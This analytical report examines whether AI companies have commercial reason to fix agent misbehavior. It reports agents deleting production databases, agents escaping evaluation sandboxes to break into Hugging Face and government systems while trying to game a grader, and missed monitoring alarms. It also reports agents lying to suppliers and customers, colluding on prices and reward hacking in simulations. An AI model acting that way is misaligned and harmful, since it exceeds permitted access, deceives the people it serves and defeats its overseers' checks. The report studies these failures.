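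The December outage cost Amazon very little. It interrupted one cost-tracking tool, which would not noticeably affect AWS's $35.6 billion in sales that quarter. Amazon still began requiring a second person to review access to live systems. It described this as a routine lesson from a small mistake, but the review is at least as useful for an agent as for a careless engineer.

### Are newer models less destructive?

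Anthropic's tests suggest that its models became much less destructive between late 2025 and spring 2026. One test measures how often a model takes destructive actions on production systems, the live systems customers use. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an unofficial online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives failure rates of 25.0% for Opus 4.5, 8.2% for Opus 4.6 and 0.8% for Mythos Preview.

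The agent at PocketOS was therefore running a model that did about three times better on this test than its predecessor. A lower failure rate still produces accidents when many people use the model. As with Anthropic's tests for cheating, the percentages are not real-world rates.

According to the same summary, Mythos Preview was less destructive than Opus 4.6 when Anthropic had the models continue sessions from Claude Code. In a separate audit, Anthropic found no case in which the final version of Mythos Preview destroyed something without disclosing it, while Opus 4.6 and earlier versions of Mythos had done so several times. Disclosure has commercial value because a customer who immediately learns of a deletion has a better chance of undoing it. Mythos Preview still took reckless shortcuts when less was at stake.

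The summaries of the later cards are positive but not very precise. In May 2026, Anthropic said reckless and destructive actions were "substantially reduced" in Opus 4.8 from Opus 4.7. It also reported fewer unnecessary refusals, so the model had not become safer simply by doing less. In June, Anthropic rated Mythos 5 roughly equal to Opus 4.8 on its behavioral tests and slightly behind Mythos Preview, and acknowledged that Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions. In July, Anthropic found "no new concerning alignment properties" in Opus 5.

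The June and July statements are about alignment in general, so they can't show whether destructive actions kept becoming less common, but they suggest that the spring's rapid improvement had slowed.

A new deletion made the news six days after Anthropic published the Opus 5 card. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), reports that Opus 5 had mistaken a developer's production database for a test one. Backups saved only part of the data. A model several versions older had made the same kind of mistake at PocketOS. One case isn't enough to estimate how often this happens, but it shows that the problem had not gone away.

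### Fixing the model or fixing what surrounds it

Replit, Railway and Amazon all responded mainly by changing what surrounds the model: databases, permissions, reviews and undo features. Anthropic's improvements are in the model. A simple formula shows how the two kinds of fix combine. Let $N$ be the number of tasks a customer gives its agent in a year, $p$ the chance that the agent attempts a damaging deletion in any one task, $b$ the share of attempts that permissions and confirmations block, $u$ the share of the remaining deletions that the customer can undo, and $L$ the loss from one that it cannot. The expected yearly loss is

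$$N \, p \, (1-b)(1-u) \, L$$

In a hypothetical example, a customer runs 20,000 tasks a year, the agent tries to delete the customer's data once every 10,000 tasks, and each deletion costs the customer $100,000. With no protection, the customer can expect to lose $200,000 a year. A model that makes a tenth as many attempts would reduce the expected loss to $20,000, as would an undo feature that works 90% of the time. Using both would reduce it to $2,000.

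Combining a more cautious model with a permission check helps less if both fail in the same cases. The model may stop attempting deletions that the check would have blocked anyway, but still attempt the rare ones where it finds a powerful access token that nobody knew was there. Heavier use can also cancel out the improvement: if a model deletes data a tenth as often per task but customers give it ten times as many tasks, they will suffer as many deletions as before.

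Safeguards outside the model are much easier to verify than the agent's behavior. A customer can test a 48-hour undo in a few minutes by deleting a dummy volume. To be 95% sure that an agent attempts a damaging deletion in fewer than one task in 10,000, the customer would need to watch about 30,000 tasks with no such attempt. Crane called written rules "advisory, not enforcing", whereas a token without delete permission can't be used to delete data, even by an agent that ignores its instructions.

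Confirmations give less protection than they seem to, because people have to read them. A programmer whose agent asks for approval a hundred times a day will soon approve requests without reading them, and one commenter at Tom's Hardware complained that many developers set their agents to approve requests automatically. Crane wanted confirmations that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner. That would work best for a few rare and irreversible actions, where the delay does little harm.

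Each of these fixes also covers only the actions its designer anticipated. Abdelwahab claims that agents cannot "go rogue" when they use Railway's connector for AI tools, because it offers only predefined actions and short-lived tokens. But the PocketOS agent did its damage by bypassing the safer routes Railway had already built. A 48-hour delay helps only if somebody notices the loss within 48 hours, which is likely for a live database but not for an old archive.

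A hosting company also cannot protect files on a programmer's own computer. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes how Claude Code allegedly deleted one developer's files. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the loss to junctions, links that make one folder appear inside another, so a command meant to empty one can also empty the other. A more careful model might have checked for such links on any machine, without anyone having to anticipate the problem.

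Fixes outside the model also protect against human mistakes, which a better model cannot do. Railway's new delay would have given antjanlaban two days to notice that the wrong volume had been deleted.

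## What did AI companies lose when their agents entered other organizations' systems?

The agents at Replit and PocketOS deleted data belonging to the customers running them. In 2026, agents from several AI developers broke into the systems of organizations unrelated to their tasks. The developers paused some training, delayed models and spent a lot of engineering time on security, but there is little sign that they lost customers.

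### The break-ins

In the largest known case, in July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, using an evaluation called ExploitGym. OpenAI meant the agents to stay in a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access, but they got out. Between July 11 and 13, they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. OpenAI adds in a longer technical report that they downloaded four private code repositories.

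The agents were trying to cheat on the test, in conditions much like those that lead coding agents to fake passing results. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other came from that group. The agents went to Hugging Face to look for solutions. Many already had the right answer but kept going because they believed the grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so the break-in did not raise their scores.

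*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) also describes a multi-day hack that the agents coordinated among themselves. The three researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI could redact their report, but they write that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted.

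OpenAI could have stopped the agents earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists several missed warnings. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet against the rules. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in only on July 20, four days after Hugging Face announced that an unknown AI agent had attacked it.

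The second major case happened earlier but became public later. On June 18, an OpenAI agent accessed non-public statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's agents accessed data on at least five Australian federal and state government websites. The agent in the Medicare case was researching public medical spending. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that it was an unreleased model under evaluation, so it was not working for a customer.

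Other developers had similar incidents:

| Developer | What happened | Setting | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Break-in at Hugging Face, July | Internal cybersecurity test | Mainly an unreleased research model, also GPT-5.6 Sol |
| OpenAI | Access to non-public Medicare statistics, June | Evaluation | Unreleased |
| Anthropic | Three cases of unauthorized access to real systems, disclosed July 30 | Cybersecurity tests in an outside company's environment | Claude models without cyber safeguards |
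| Anthropic | Unauthorized actions on the live internet, disclosed August 4 | Tests by the UK AI Security Institute | Claude Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards |
| Meta | Hack of another organization's system, disclosed that summer | Test by an outside company | A model in development |

Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions in the British tests, most of them by Mythos 5 and two involving GPT-5.6 Sol. The actions included attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project.

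All of these incidents arose in training or testing, not in products that customers were using. OpenAI found that the instructions and software around its models in ChatGPT could make them over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tests. It also concluded that the safeguards on its commercial products would have prevented the Hugging Face incident.

That is only partly reassuring for customers, because OpenAI ran these checks itself after the event, and GPT-5.6 Sol was also a commercial model. Customers were using the same model with more safeguards. In a later simulation without those safeguards, Sol went after forbidden targets in 56% of tests, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model released in September, did so in none.

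### Pauses and delays at OpenAI

Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped using its most advanced models in research runs that could execute code or reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until August 28, and on September 1 it was still holding back some smaller experiments.

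OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no total. Work on products for customers continued, according to Fortune (2026), so the delays did not directly interrupt sales.

OpenAI paused work again after discovering on September 20 that a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. This time it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with its own staff's use of them. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on October 1, after OpenAI had used teams of agents to find weaknesses in its defenses and fixed the ones they found.

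The second pause lasted only 11 days, but it led to a more permanent restriction. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* describes the replacement as a closed environment where agents practice on stored copies of web pages. If agents learn less from stored pages than from live ones, the restriction will keep lowering the models' performance, though the loss will be small if the copies are good enough.

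On September 28, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. This is the clearest case of misbehavior keeping a product off the market. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, its most aligned so far and praised it for staying within its authorized scope.

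The lost revenue is hard to estimate because customers could still buy GPT-6 Astra, and subscribers pay the same monthly fee whether they use it or the newer model. OpenAI would have lost money mainly on customers who needed the newer model's abilities, or who chose a rival because it had a better product that month.

### Anthropic's costs began before the summer

Anthropic began investigating its own tests in July because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face incident. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), after finding the three break-ins it paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, its internal ones. It also paused the riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. By August 31, it had resumed both kinds of evaluation and most of the training.

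Anthropic also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. This probably cost more than the summer pauses, but the July break-ins did not cause it. The effort began in early April, when Anthropic's security team decided that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defenses. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their normal work.

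Anthropic had already lost some training time to reward hacking. In February it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model began writing notes to an imagined reviewer and adding excessive disclaimers to game a reward for honesty. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the environments.

In its spring work, Anthropic concentrated on its own systems and paid too little attention to evaluations, especially those in other companies' environments. The July break-ins happened in such an environment.

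### How much money was involved

Experts told Fortune in early August that the computing needed to investigate the Hugging Face incident had probably cost OpenAI between $4 million and $15 million. In the fall, OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to have its models search about 50 petabytes of records for other incidents, using around 7,000 dedicated graphics processors (GPUs). That is about $3 per GPU per hour. OpenAI also estimated that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the activity it monitors.

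These sums are small for OpenAI. Press reports in mid-August put its revenue at an annual rate of more than $40 billion, or about $110 million a day. The highest estimate for the investigation is less than four hours of revenue. If the search of old records lasted a year, it would cost about $183 million, less than 0.5% of a year's revenue at that rate.

Moving computing power to alignment could cost much more. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the Australian parliament that the share used to improve alignment had "substantially increased" to a low double-digit percentage, but he did not give the earlier share. If a company spends $20 billion a year on computing, moving another 5% of it to alignment costs $1 billion a year. Some of that work would also make the models more useful, so not all of the $1 billion would be a cost of misbehavior.

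Delay is probably the other large cost. If a new model would add $10 billion to a company's annual revenue, releasing it two weeks late would cost about $384 million, many times the estimated cost of the investigation. But a two-week pause in training may delay a release by less than that, because staff can do other work in the meantime and the release may already be waiting for something else.

The cost of a delay also depends on competitors. A company that pauses alone may lose customers to a rival's better model, but if its rivals pause too, they all keep roughly the same positions. Anthropic wrote in August that the world would benefit from a verifiable way for the industry to coordinate its pace. Its argument was about safety, but such coordination would also mean that each company loses less business when it pauses.

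### Did customers punish the companies?

On September 29, Axios put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue at nearly $70 billion, citing unnamed sources. If both this figure and the August one are right, revenue rose by up to 75% in less than seven weeks, while the company was dealing with the worst incident in its history. A rise that steep calls for some caution, since OpenAI did not confirm the figure and the two reports may have measured revenue differently or over different periods.

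Even a much smaller rise would make a large loss of business over Hugging Face very unlikely, but it could hide a smaller loss, as with Cursor. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3, which probably attracted new spending. The Australian government revealed the Medicare breach less than a week before the Axios report, too late to affect the figure. Businesses with annual contracts also usually can't leave until the contract ends.

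Customers also had little direct reason to leave. OpenAI said the Hugging Face incident had not affected their data or the products they used. When an agent deletes a database or fakes a test, it usually harms a customer, who can cancel. Here most of the known harm fell on outside organizations, and those that weren't customers had no subscription to cancel. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents.

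Customers who cared about the incidents would have had trouble finding a leading developer that had no such incidents, because Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed break-ins by their agents. When the leading developers share a fault, customers have little reason to leave one for another over it, so each developer has less commercial reason to fix it than if it were the only one with the problem.

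OpenAI's response may have annoyed some customers. The company warned that Astra's new safety checks could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT, a user may have to review a flagged action before the agent continues. When an agent runs through OpenAI's API, a flagged action stops the task.

The most informative evidence would be renewal rates among customers with strict security requirements, such as banks and government agencies. If these customers began leaving OpenAI after July at a faster rate than others, the incidents would be a likely reason. OpenAI has these figures but has not published them.

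### Inquiries and new rules

An official at the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, confirmed on September 30 that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Axios reported that the investigation was under way before OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in, so it can't be simply a response to the break-in. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI in September that is specifically about the break-in.

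OpenAI learned of the Medicare breach in August but did not tell the Australian government until September 10, when it emailed a publicly listed address. Sam Altman had met Australia's deputy prime minister in early September without mentioning the breach. Kwon later said that Altman had not yet known about it. At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on October 6, Kwon apologized and said the company's response "was not good enough".

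OpenAI seems to have escaped any penalty in Australia. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that OpenAI's agent broke no existing law and that police had opened no investigation, because nobody had formally reported a crime. It adds that the company was not expected to face consequences.

The government instead decided to change the law, as Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports. Under the plan it announced on November 10, AI companies will have to report misaligned behavior and cyber incidents, and a new regulator will be able to impose significant penalties. The government is also considering a criminal offense for companies that fail to prevent serious misconduct by their models. It plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. A parliamentary committee later made 46 recommendations,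 but Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026) notes that they do not change current law by themselves.

New rules will burden OpenAI, but the burden is badly targeted because the rules will apply to every frontier developer, including any whose agents never broke into another organization's systems. OpenAI will therefore bear only part of the burden that its agents helped to create. Anthropic told the inquiry it had found no breaches of Australian government systems by its agents, and it will presumably have to meet the same requirements.

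Companies could also have learned from the episode to keep quiet about breaches. Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not reported it. Nearly all of the political damage therefore followed from a disclosure that was at the company's own discretion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*. The Australian proposals address this problem, because companies that report promptly should receive some protection from penalties.

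Compensation has been a small part of AI companies' losses. OpenAI's August account of how it would respond to the Hugging Face incident lists security, monitoring and alignment work but no payment to Hugging Face. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. His statement would not prevent a negligence claim, which does not require malice, but it suggests that Hugging Face was not eager for a legal dispute.

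### Why the companies paused

OpenAI attributed its August pause to the Hugging Face incident and early evidence about Astra. Its safety rules, called the Preparedness Framework, require stronger safeguards for a model with "Critical" cybersecurity abilities, even during development. On August 7, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached that level.

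OpenAI's rules explain some of what followed, such as the extra monitoring of Astra, but not the first shutdown. OpenAI stopped many research runs immediately after the incident, before reaching its conclusion about Astra. It also wrote that it needed an approach that went beyond the current framework. This suggests that it had reasons to stop the runs other than following its rules.

A simpler motive for the first shutdown is that the agents were also attacking OpenAI. In early July they knocked out an internal service that supplies software to its research environment, and between July 13 and 19 they gained full control of one of its research clusters. Because this harm fell on OpenAI itself, the company had strong reason to stop the agents even if no customer, court or government ever heard about the attacks.

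Fear of lawsuits probably mattered less at first, since OpenAI published a detailed account of its own missed warnings that anyone harmed could use as evidence against it. That fear is harder to rule out as a reason for the later caution, because a second break-in would look much more like negligence after a company had publicly called an incident a "warning shot".

Government pressure explains OpenAI's promises about disclosure better than it explains the training pauses. The company paused training in the summer, months before Australia announced its new rules, although US lawmakers were already discussing an "AI Kill Switch" bill in August. OpenAI and Anthropic also had a commercial reason to stay on good terms with Australia, because both had agreed to buy computing power from large data centers that were still awaiting approval there.

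There is hardly any direct evidence that customers demanded the pauses. Business customers could not see OpenAI's training runs until the company described them, and the runs it stopped in July included research models they could never have bought. Still, these customers have an interest in agents that stay within their permissions, which may have influenced the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra.

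Staff concern is another possible motive. Dan Shipper, chief executive of the software company Every, told Axios that researchers at the AI labs were worried because the problem had apparently gone on longer and been more widespread than they first thought. His account is secondhand, but it agrees with what OpenAI later found in its records.

OpenAI responded more strongly in September than it had in June. In June, staff knew that agents in an evaluation were sending each other messages and using an internal service to reach other systems, but they let the evaluation continue. In September, OpenAI halted work on its most capable models for 11 days after one model gained limited internet access. By then it had better monitoring and a clearer idea of what such agents could do. It also faced a Senate inquiry and the Australian government's anger, so both public pressure and the company's own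 judgment had shifted toward a stronger response.

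## Can a dishonest AI agent earn more for the business that runs it?

The break-ins of 2026 earned the AI developers nothing, but an agent that lies to customers or suppliers can make money for its operator. The operator has little reason to report such lies as a defect, just as a chatbot company has little reason to object to flattery that keeps users coming back. Some of the highest-earning agents in simulations lie, but it is much less clear that lying is why they earn more.

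### A vending machine run for profit

In Vending-Bench 2, a benchmark from the testing company Andon Labs, an agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. It starts with $500, orders stock, negotiates with suppliers, sets prices and pays daily fees. Some suppliers are adversarial, deliveries can be late or fail, and customers demand refunds, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. The score is the agent's money at the end of the year, averaged over five runs, so a lie lowers the score only if it costs the agent money. Manthorpe (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 4.6* that the agent's instructions are to do "whatever it takes to maximise your bank balance".

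In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished with an average of $8,017.59. The previous record, set by Google's Gemini 3 Pro, was $5,478.16. Excluding the initial $500, Opus 4.6 made 51% more profit than Gemini 3 Pro.

Andon Labs found that Claude Opus 4.6 "took concerning actions more often than prior models", according to Inc. The model colluded on prices, deceived other players, exploited a desperate one, and lied to suppliers about exclusivity and to customers about refunds. *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* reports that it told a customer it had processed a refund when it had not.

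These tactics probably explain only part of the record. Opus 4.6 beat Gemini 3 Pro by $2,539. Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026), a fan site's summary of Andon Labs' report, puts the savings from avoided refunds at hundreds of dollars. Even savings of $900 would be only 35% of that lead. Lies to suppliers may have saved more, but a skilled negotiator could have got some of the same discounts honestly.

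The price collusion happened in Vending-Bench Arena, a separate version in which several agents run machines at the same location, so it did not contribute to the $8,017. There, Opus 4.6 organized a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3, according to Futurism. The model also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and denied it months later.

It is debatable whether any of this was misalignment. The model had instructions to do "whatever it takes", although a shop owner who said that to a new manager would not normally mean fraud. Manthorpe also reports that the model worked out it was in a simulation, and a model may lie more readily if it believes no real person will lose money.

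### Did any honest model earn as much?

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview behaved much like Opus 4.6. Opus 4.8, tested in May 2026, fixed prices less often and showed none of the other tactics. But Andon Labs' *Learnings from testing Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) reports that it did "much worse" than Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

Honesty may explain this result, but there are other plausible explanations. At its maximum effort setting, Opus 4.8 used about five times as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.7. It therefore had to compress its memory more than twice as often, which makes it harder for an agent to keep track of its business. It also did worse on another Andon Labs benchmark, so its problems weren't limited to vending machines.

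Opus 4.8 may also have been too easy to cheat. An agent that trusts dishonest suppliers will lose money whether or not it lies itself. In a post relayed by Backlist, an Andon Labs co-founder named weak robustness against adversarial agents as one reason for the model's low score. Anthropic had found Opus 4.8 somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several settings, including attacks that hide malicious instructions in material an agent reads.

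GPT-5.5 is the most plausible candidate for a model that earns a lot honestly, but the evidence is weak. In June, Andon Labs ran it in the Arena against Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, a newer Anthropic model. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that only Fable 5 initiated price collusion. An agent that doesn't initiate collusion may still join it or lie to its suppliers, so this doesn't establish that GPT-5.5 earned its money honestly.

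Fable 5 also used tactics that Opus 4.8 had largely dropped. It falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price, and it planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock. In other business simulations at Andon Labs, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

Claude Opus 5 then set a record of $11,182. It invented supplier bids, broke agreements with rival agents and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. The article describes a simulation with competing agents, so the figure may not be directly comparable with Opus 4.6's.

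Comparing different models can't settle the question, because a newer model may be both better at business and more willing to lie. A better test would be to run one model many times, block its false statements in half the runs, and compare the final balances.

### Training models to win an audience

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) comes closer to such a test by comparing models before and after training for commercial success. Two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for Amazon electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news articles.

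For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini then simulated 20 people with different personalities, who each chose the message they preferred. In one version of the training, the model learned to imitate the message that the majority chose. In another, called text feedback, it also learned to predict what the simulated people had thought of the two messages.

El and Zou measured success by having each trained model compete with its untrained version on 1,024 new items, where a win rate of 50% would mean no improvement. To measure deception, they gave GPT-4o the source material and the message, and asked it whether the message misrepresented the facts. They checked this method by hand on 20 sales pitches and agreed with GPT-4o on 18. The other two were misleading pitches that GPT-4o had missed.

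The table shows the results for text feedback. "Flagged" means misrepresentation in sales and disinformation in the other two tasks.

| Task | Model | Win rate against untrained version | Flagged before training | Flagged after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
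| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The paper's summary makes the sales result sound more dramatic by pairing a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The 6.3% is how far a 56.3% win rate exceeds an even split, and it comes from the simpler method, which raised Llama's deception by only 5.7%. The 14.0% comes from text feedback and is a relative increase, from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more misleading pitches in 1,024. When El and Zou ran the check on the untrained model three times, the rate varied from 1.76% to 2.54%, so the increase could easily be noise.

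Misleading pitches also can't explain most of Llama's sales gain. Its win rate rose by 5.9 percentage points, while its rate of pitches flagged as misleading rose by 0.3 points. Even if every additional flagged pitch had turned a loss into a win, that would account for only about 5% of the gain. A seller could probably discard the flagged pitches and keep nearly all of the extra sales.

The social media results are more worrying. Qwen's disinformation nearly tripled, and by the same calculation it could account for up to about 40% of the gain. One of its posts raised the death toll in a bombing from at least 78 to 80. But Llama won more readers while spreading less disinformation, so a larger audience doesn't always come with more disinformation.

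The results also depend on the simulated audience. When El and Zou described audience members by age, income and similar facts instead of personal biographies, misrepresentation in sales still rose by 18% on average, but election disinformation did not. The deception occurred even though the models were prompted to stay truthful. An operator can therefore get some deceptive marketing without asking for it, and would have to check the messages to detect it.

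### Higher prices without a lie

An agent can also profit at customers' expense without deceiving anyone. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two language-model agents set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. They instructed each agent to maximize long-run profit and never suggested colluding or avoiding price wars. The agents could see both firms' past prices and leave notes for themselves, but could not communicate with each other.

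If the firms charge $p_1$ and $p_2$, firm 1 sells

$$q_1 = 100 \cdot \frac{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25} + e^{(2-p_2)/0.25} + 1}$$

units and earns $(p_1 - 1)\,q_1$, since each unit costs 1 to make. The competitive price is 1.47. At that price, neither firm could earn more in a single round by changing its price alone. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge 1.92.

When both firms charge 1.92, each earns 33.75 per round. If one cuts its price to 1.66, it earns about 41 in that round. But if the other responds and both end up at the competitive price, each earns 22.29 per round from then on. The firm that cut its price gains about 7 once and then earns over 11 less in every later round, so an agent that expects retaliation has good reason to keep its price high.

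The GPT-4 agents set prices above the competitive level with both prompts the researchers tried. With a prompt mentioning that lower prices increase sales, the average price was about 1.69. With a prompt repeating the importance of profit, prices were higher and profits nearly reached the monopoly level. When Fish and colleagues reran the profit prompt with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, the average price was 1.79 and profits were 22% above the competitive level.

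Concern about price wars was part of the reason for the high prices. The researchers returned to earlier points in the experiment and replaced an agent's notes with advice to avoid a price war. This raised the agent's price by an average of about 5% of the monopoly markup. Advice to undercut the competitor lowered prices by a similar amount.

An operator gains most when its competitor's agent keeps prices high. When the two agents had different prompts, the one that charged less earned more. The high prices were therefore profitable mainly because both firms' agents tended to charge them.

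These agents did what their operators asked, so no operator would report a fault. The shoppers who pay more are customers of the two firms, not the AI developer, so the developer doesn't bear their loss. Even a careful merchant might not notice the problem. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it said it would not.

### From simulation to market

Real customers can punish a lie in ways that simulated ones can't. One trained model in *Moloch's Bargain* described a watch case as silicone, which the product description did not mention. The simulated buyers only chose between pitches, but a real buyer might return the case and leave a bad review. El and Zou acknowledge that real users may penalize invented claims. They also showed people pairs of Llama's product descriptions, and people preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons.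 This confirms that training made the writing more persuasive, but these people never received a product either.

Lost customers can quickly make small frauds unprofitable. If a regular customer of a vending machine brings in $2 of profit a week, refusing them a $3.50 refund is profitable only if fewer than about one in 30 customers treated this way stop buying for a year. Lawsuits take longer. Jake Moffatt won his case against Air Canada 15 months after its chatbot misled him, so a similar claim could be decided after Vending-Bench's single simulated year ends.

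Real vending agents have operated only on a small scale. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven machines in the offices of AI and related companies, with total sales of just over $14,000. That is about $2,000 per machine, too little to show whether dishonesty would increase profits. Futurism reported that an AI-run machine lost money in a newsroom trial.

Fish and colleagues note that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have adopted generative AI pricing tools. They also cite research finding that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. Neither is evidence of collusion, since better predictions of what customers will pay can also raise markups.

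A dishonest agent can also create legal costs for the business. US law prohibits deceptive sales practices, and a false claim about a product's material could break that law even if a model wrote it. Competition authorities have also acted against pricing software. In November 2025, the US Department of Justice reached a civil settlement with RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The settlement requires RealPage to use rental data at least 12 months old and accept a court-appointed monitor. The case was about pooling competitors' private data, not about an agent that learned to collude on its own.

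Criminal enforcement is less developed. According to Hogan Lovells' *DOJ antitrust official lays out criminal enforcement playbook for algorithmic pricing cases*, the US Justice Department's antitrust division had not brought a criminal case over an algorithmic pricing tool by May 2026. A&O Shearman's *US DOJ signals criminal risk for AI powered pricing tools* mentions a 2015 case that involved pricing algorithms, but it ended in a plea deal, so the courts have not tested criminal liability for algorithmic pricing.

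Operators who knowingly profit from an agent's collusion still take a serious risk. In the speech *Old Crime, New Code*, Glad, who is in charge of US criminal antitrust enforcement, argues that intent lies in the human decision to contribute to and rely on a system. He adds that every query to a pricing model leaves a log. Opus 4.6 wrote "My pricing coordination worked!" in the Arena, and a sentence like that in a company's records would help a prosecutor.

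However, US law against price-fixing requires an agreement. Glad notes that two courts dismissed cases over hotel pricing software mainly because the plaintiffs had not alleged an agreement among the competing hotels. The agents that Fish and colleagues tested exchanged no private data and made no agreement. If two shops separately bought such agents and each asked its agent only for profit, both could charge more than the competitive price, and a prosecutor would struggle to show that anyone had agreed to it.

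## What makes a company pay to fix a misbehavior?

Cursor took about three hours to correct a rule its support bot had invented, but two shops with price-setting agents could overcharge for years without anyone reporting a fault. Five conditions seem to explain much of the difference: whether customers notice the behavior, how soon they notice, whether they can trace it to the vendor, whether the person harmed is the one who pays, and whether the behavior also raises use or revenue.

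| Case | Do customers notice? | How soon? | Traceable to the vendor? | Does the person harmed pay the vendor? | Raises use or revenue? | Effect on the incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor's invented rule | Yes | Hours | Yes | Yes | No | Angry subscribers could cancel at once, and the false rule earned Cursor nothing. |
| Air Canada's chatbot | Yes | When the airline refuses the refund | Yes, with a screenshot | Yes | Slightly | The airline kept the full fare unless a customer went to the trouble of suing. |
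| ChatGPT's April 2025 update | Some do | Hours or days | Yes | Often, though many use it free | Yes, in the A/B test | Public ridicule outweighed good usage figures, and the old version was ready. |
| GPT-4o in the longer run | Often not | Months, if ever | Disputed in court | Not always | Probably | Fans complained within days of losing it, while lawsuits over harm take years. |
| Faked tests | Eventually | Days to months | With effort | Usually | Can raise benchmark scores | Broken code costs the paying customer time, but only a traced fault costs the vendor. |
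| Deleted databases | Yes | Minutes to hours | Yes, but several companies share the blame | Only some of them | No | Nobody profits from a deletion, and an undo feature is cheap. |
| Break-ins by AI agents | Rarely | Weeks | Mostly through the developer's own records | Usually not | No | The agents also attacked OpenAI's systems, so it had reason to act without complaints. |
| Companion apps' farewells | Some do | At once | Yes | Often | Yes, in minutes of use | The curiosity hook kept people longest without making them want to quit. |
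| Price-setting agents (simulated) | No | Perhaps never | Hardly | No, shoppers pay the merchant | Yes, for the merchant | The only party who could easily spot the behavior profits from it. |

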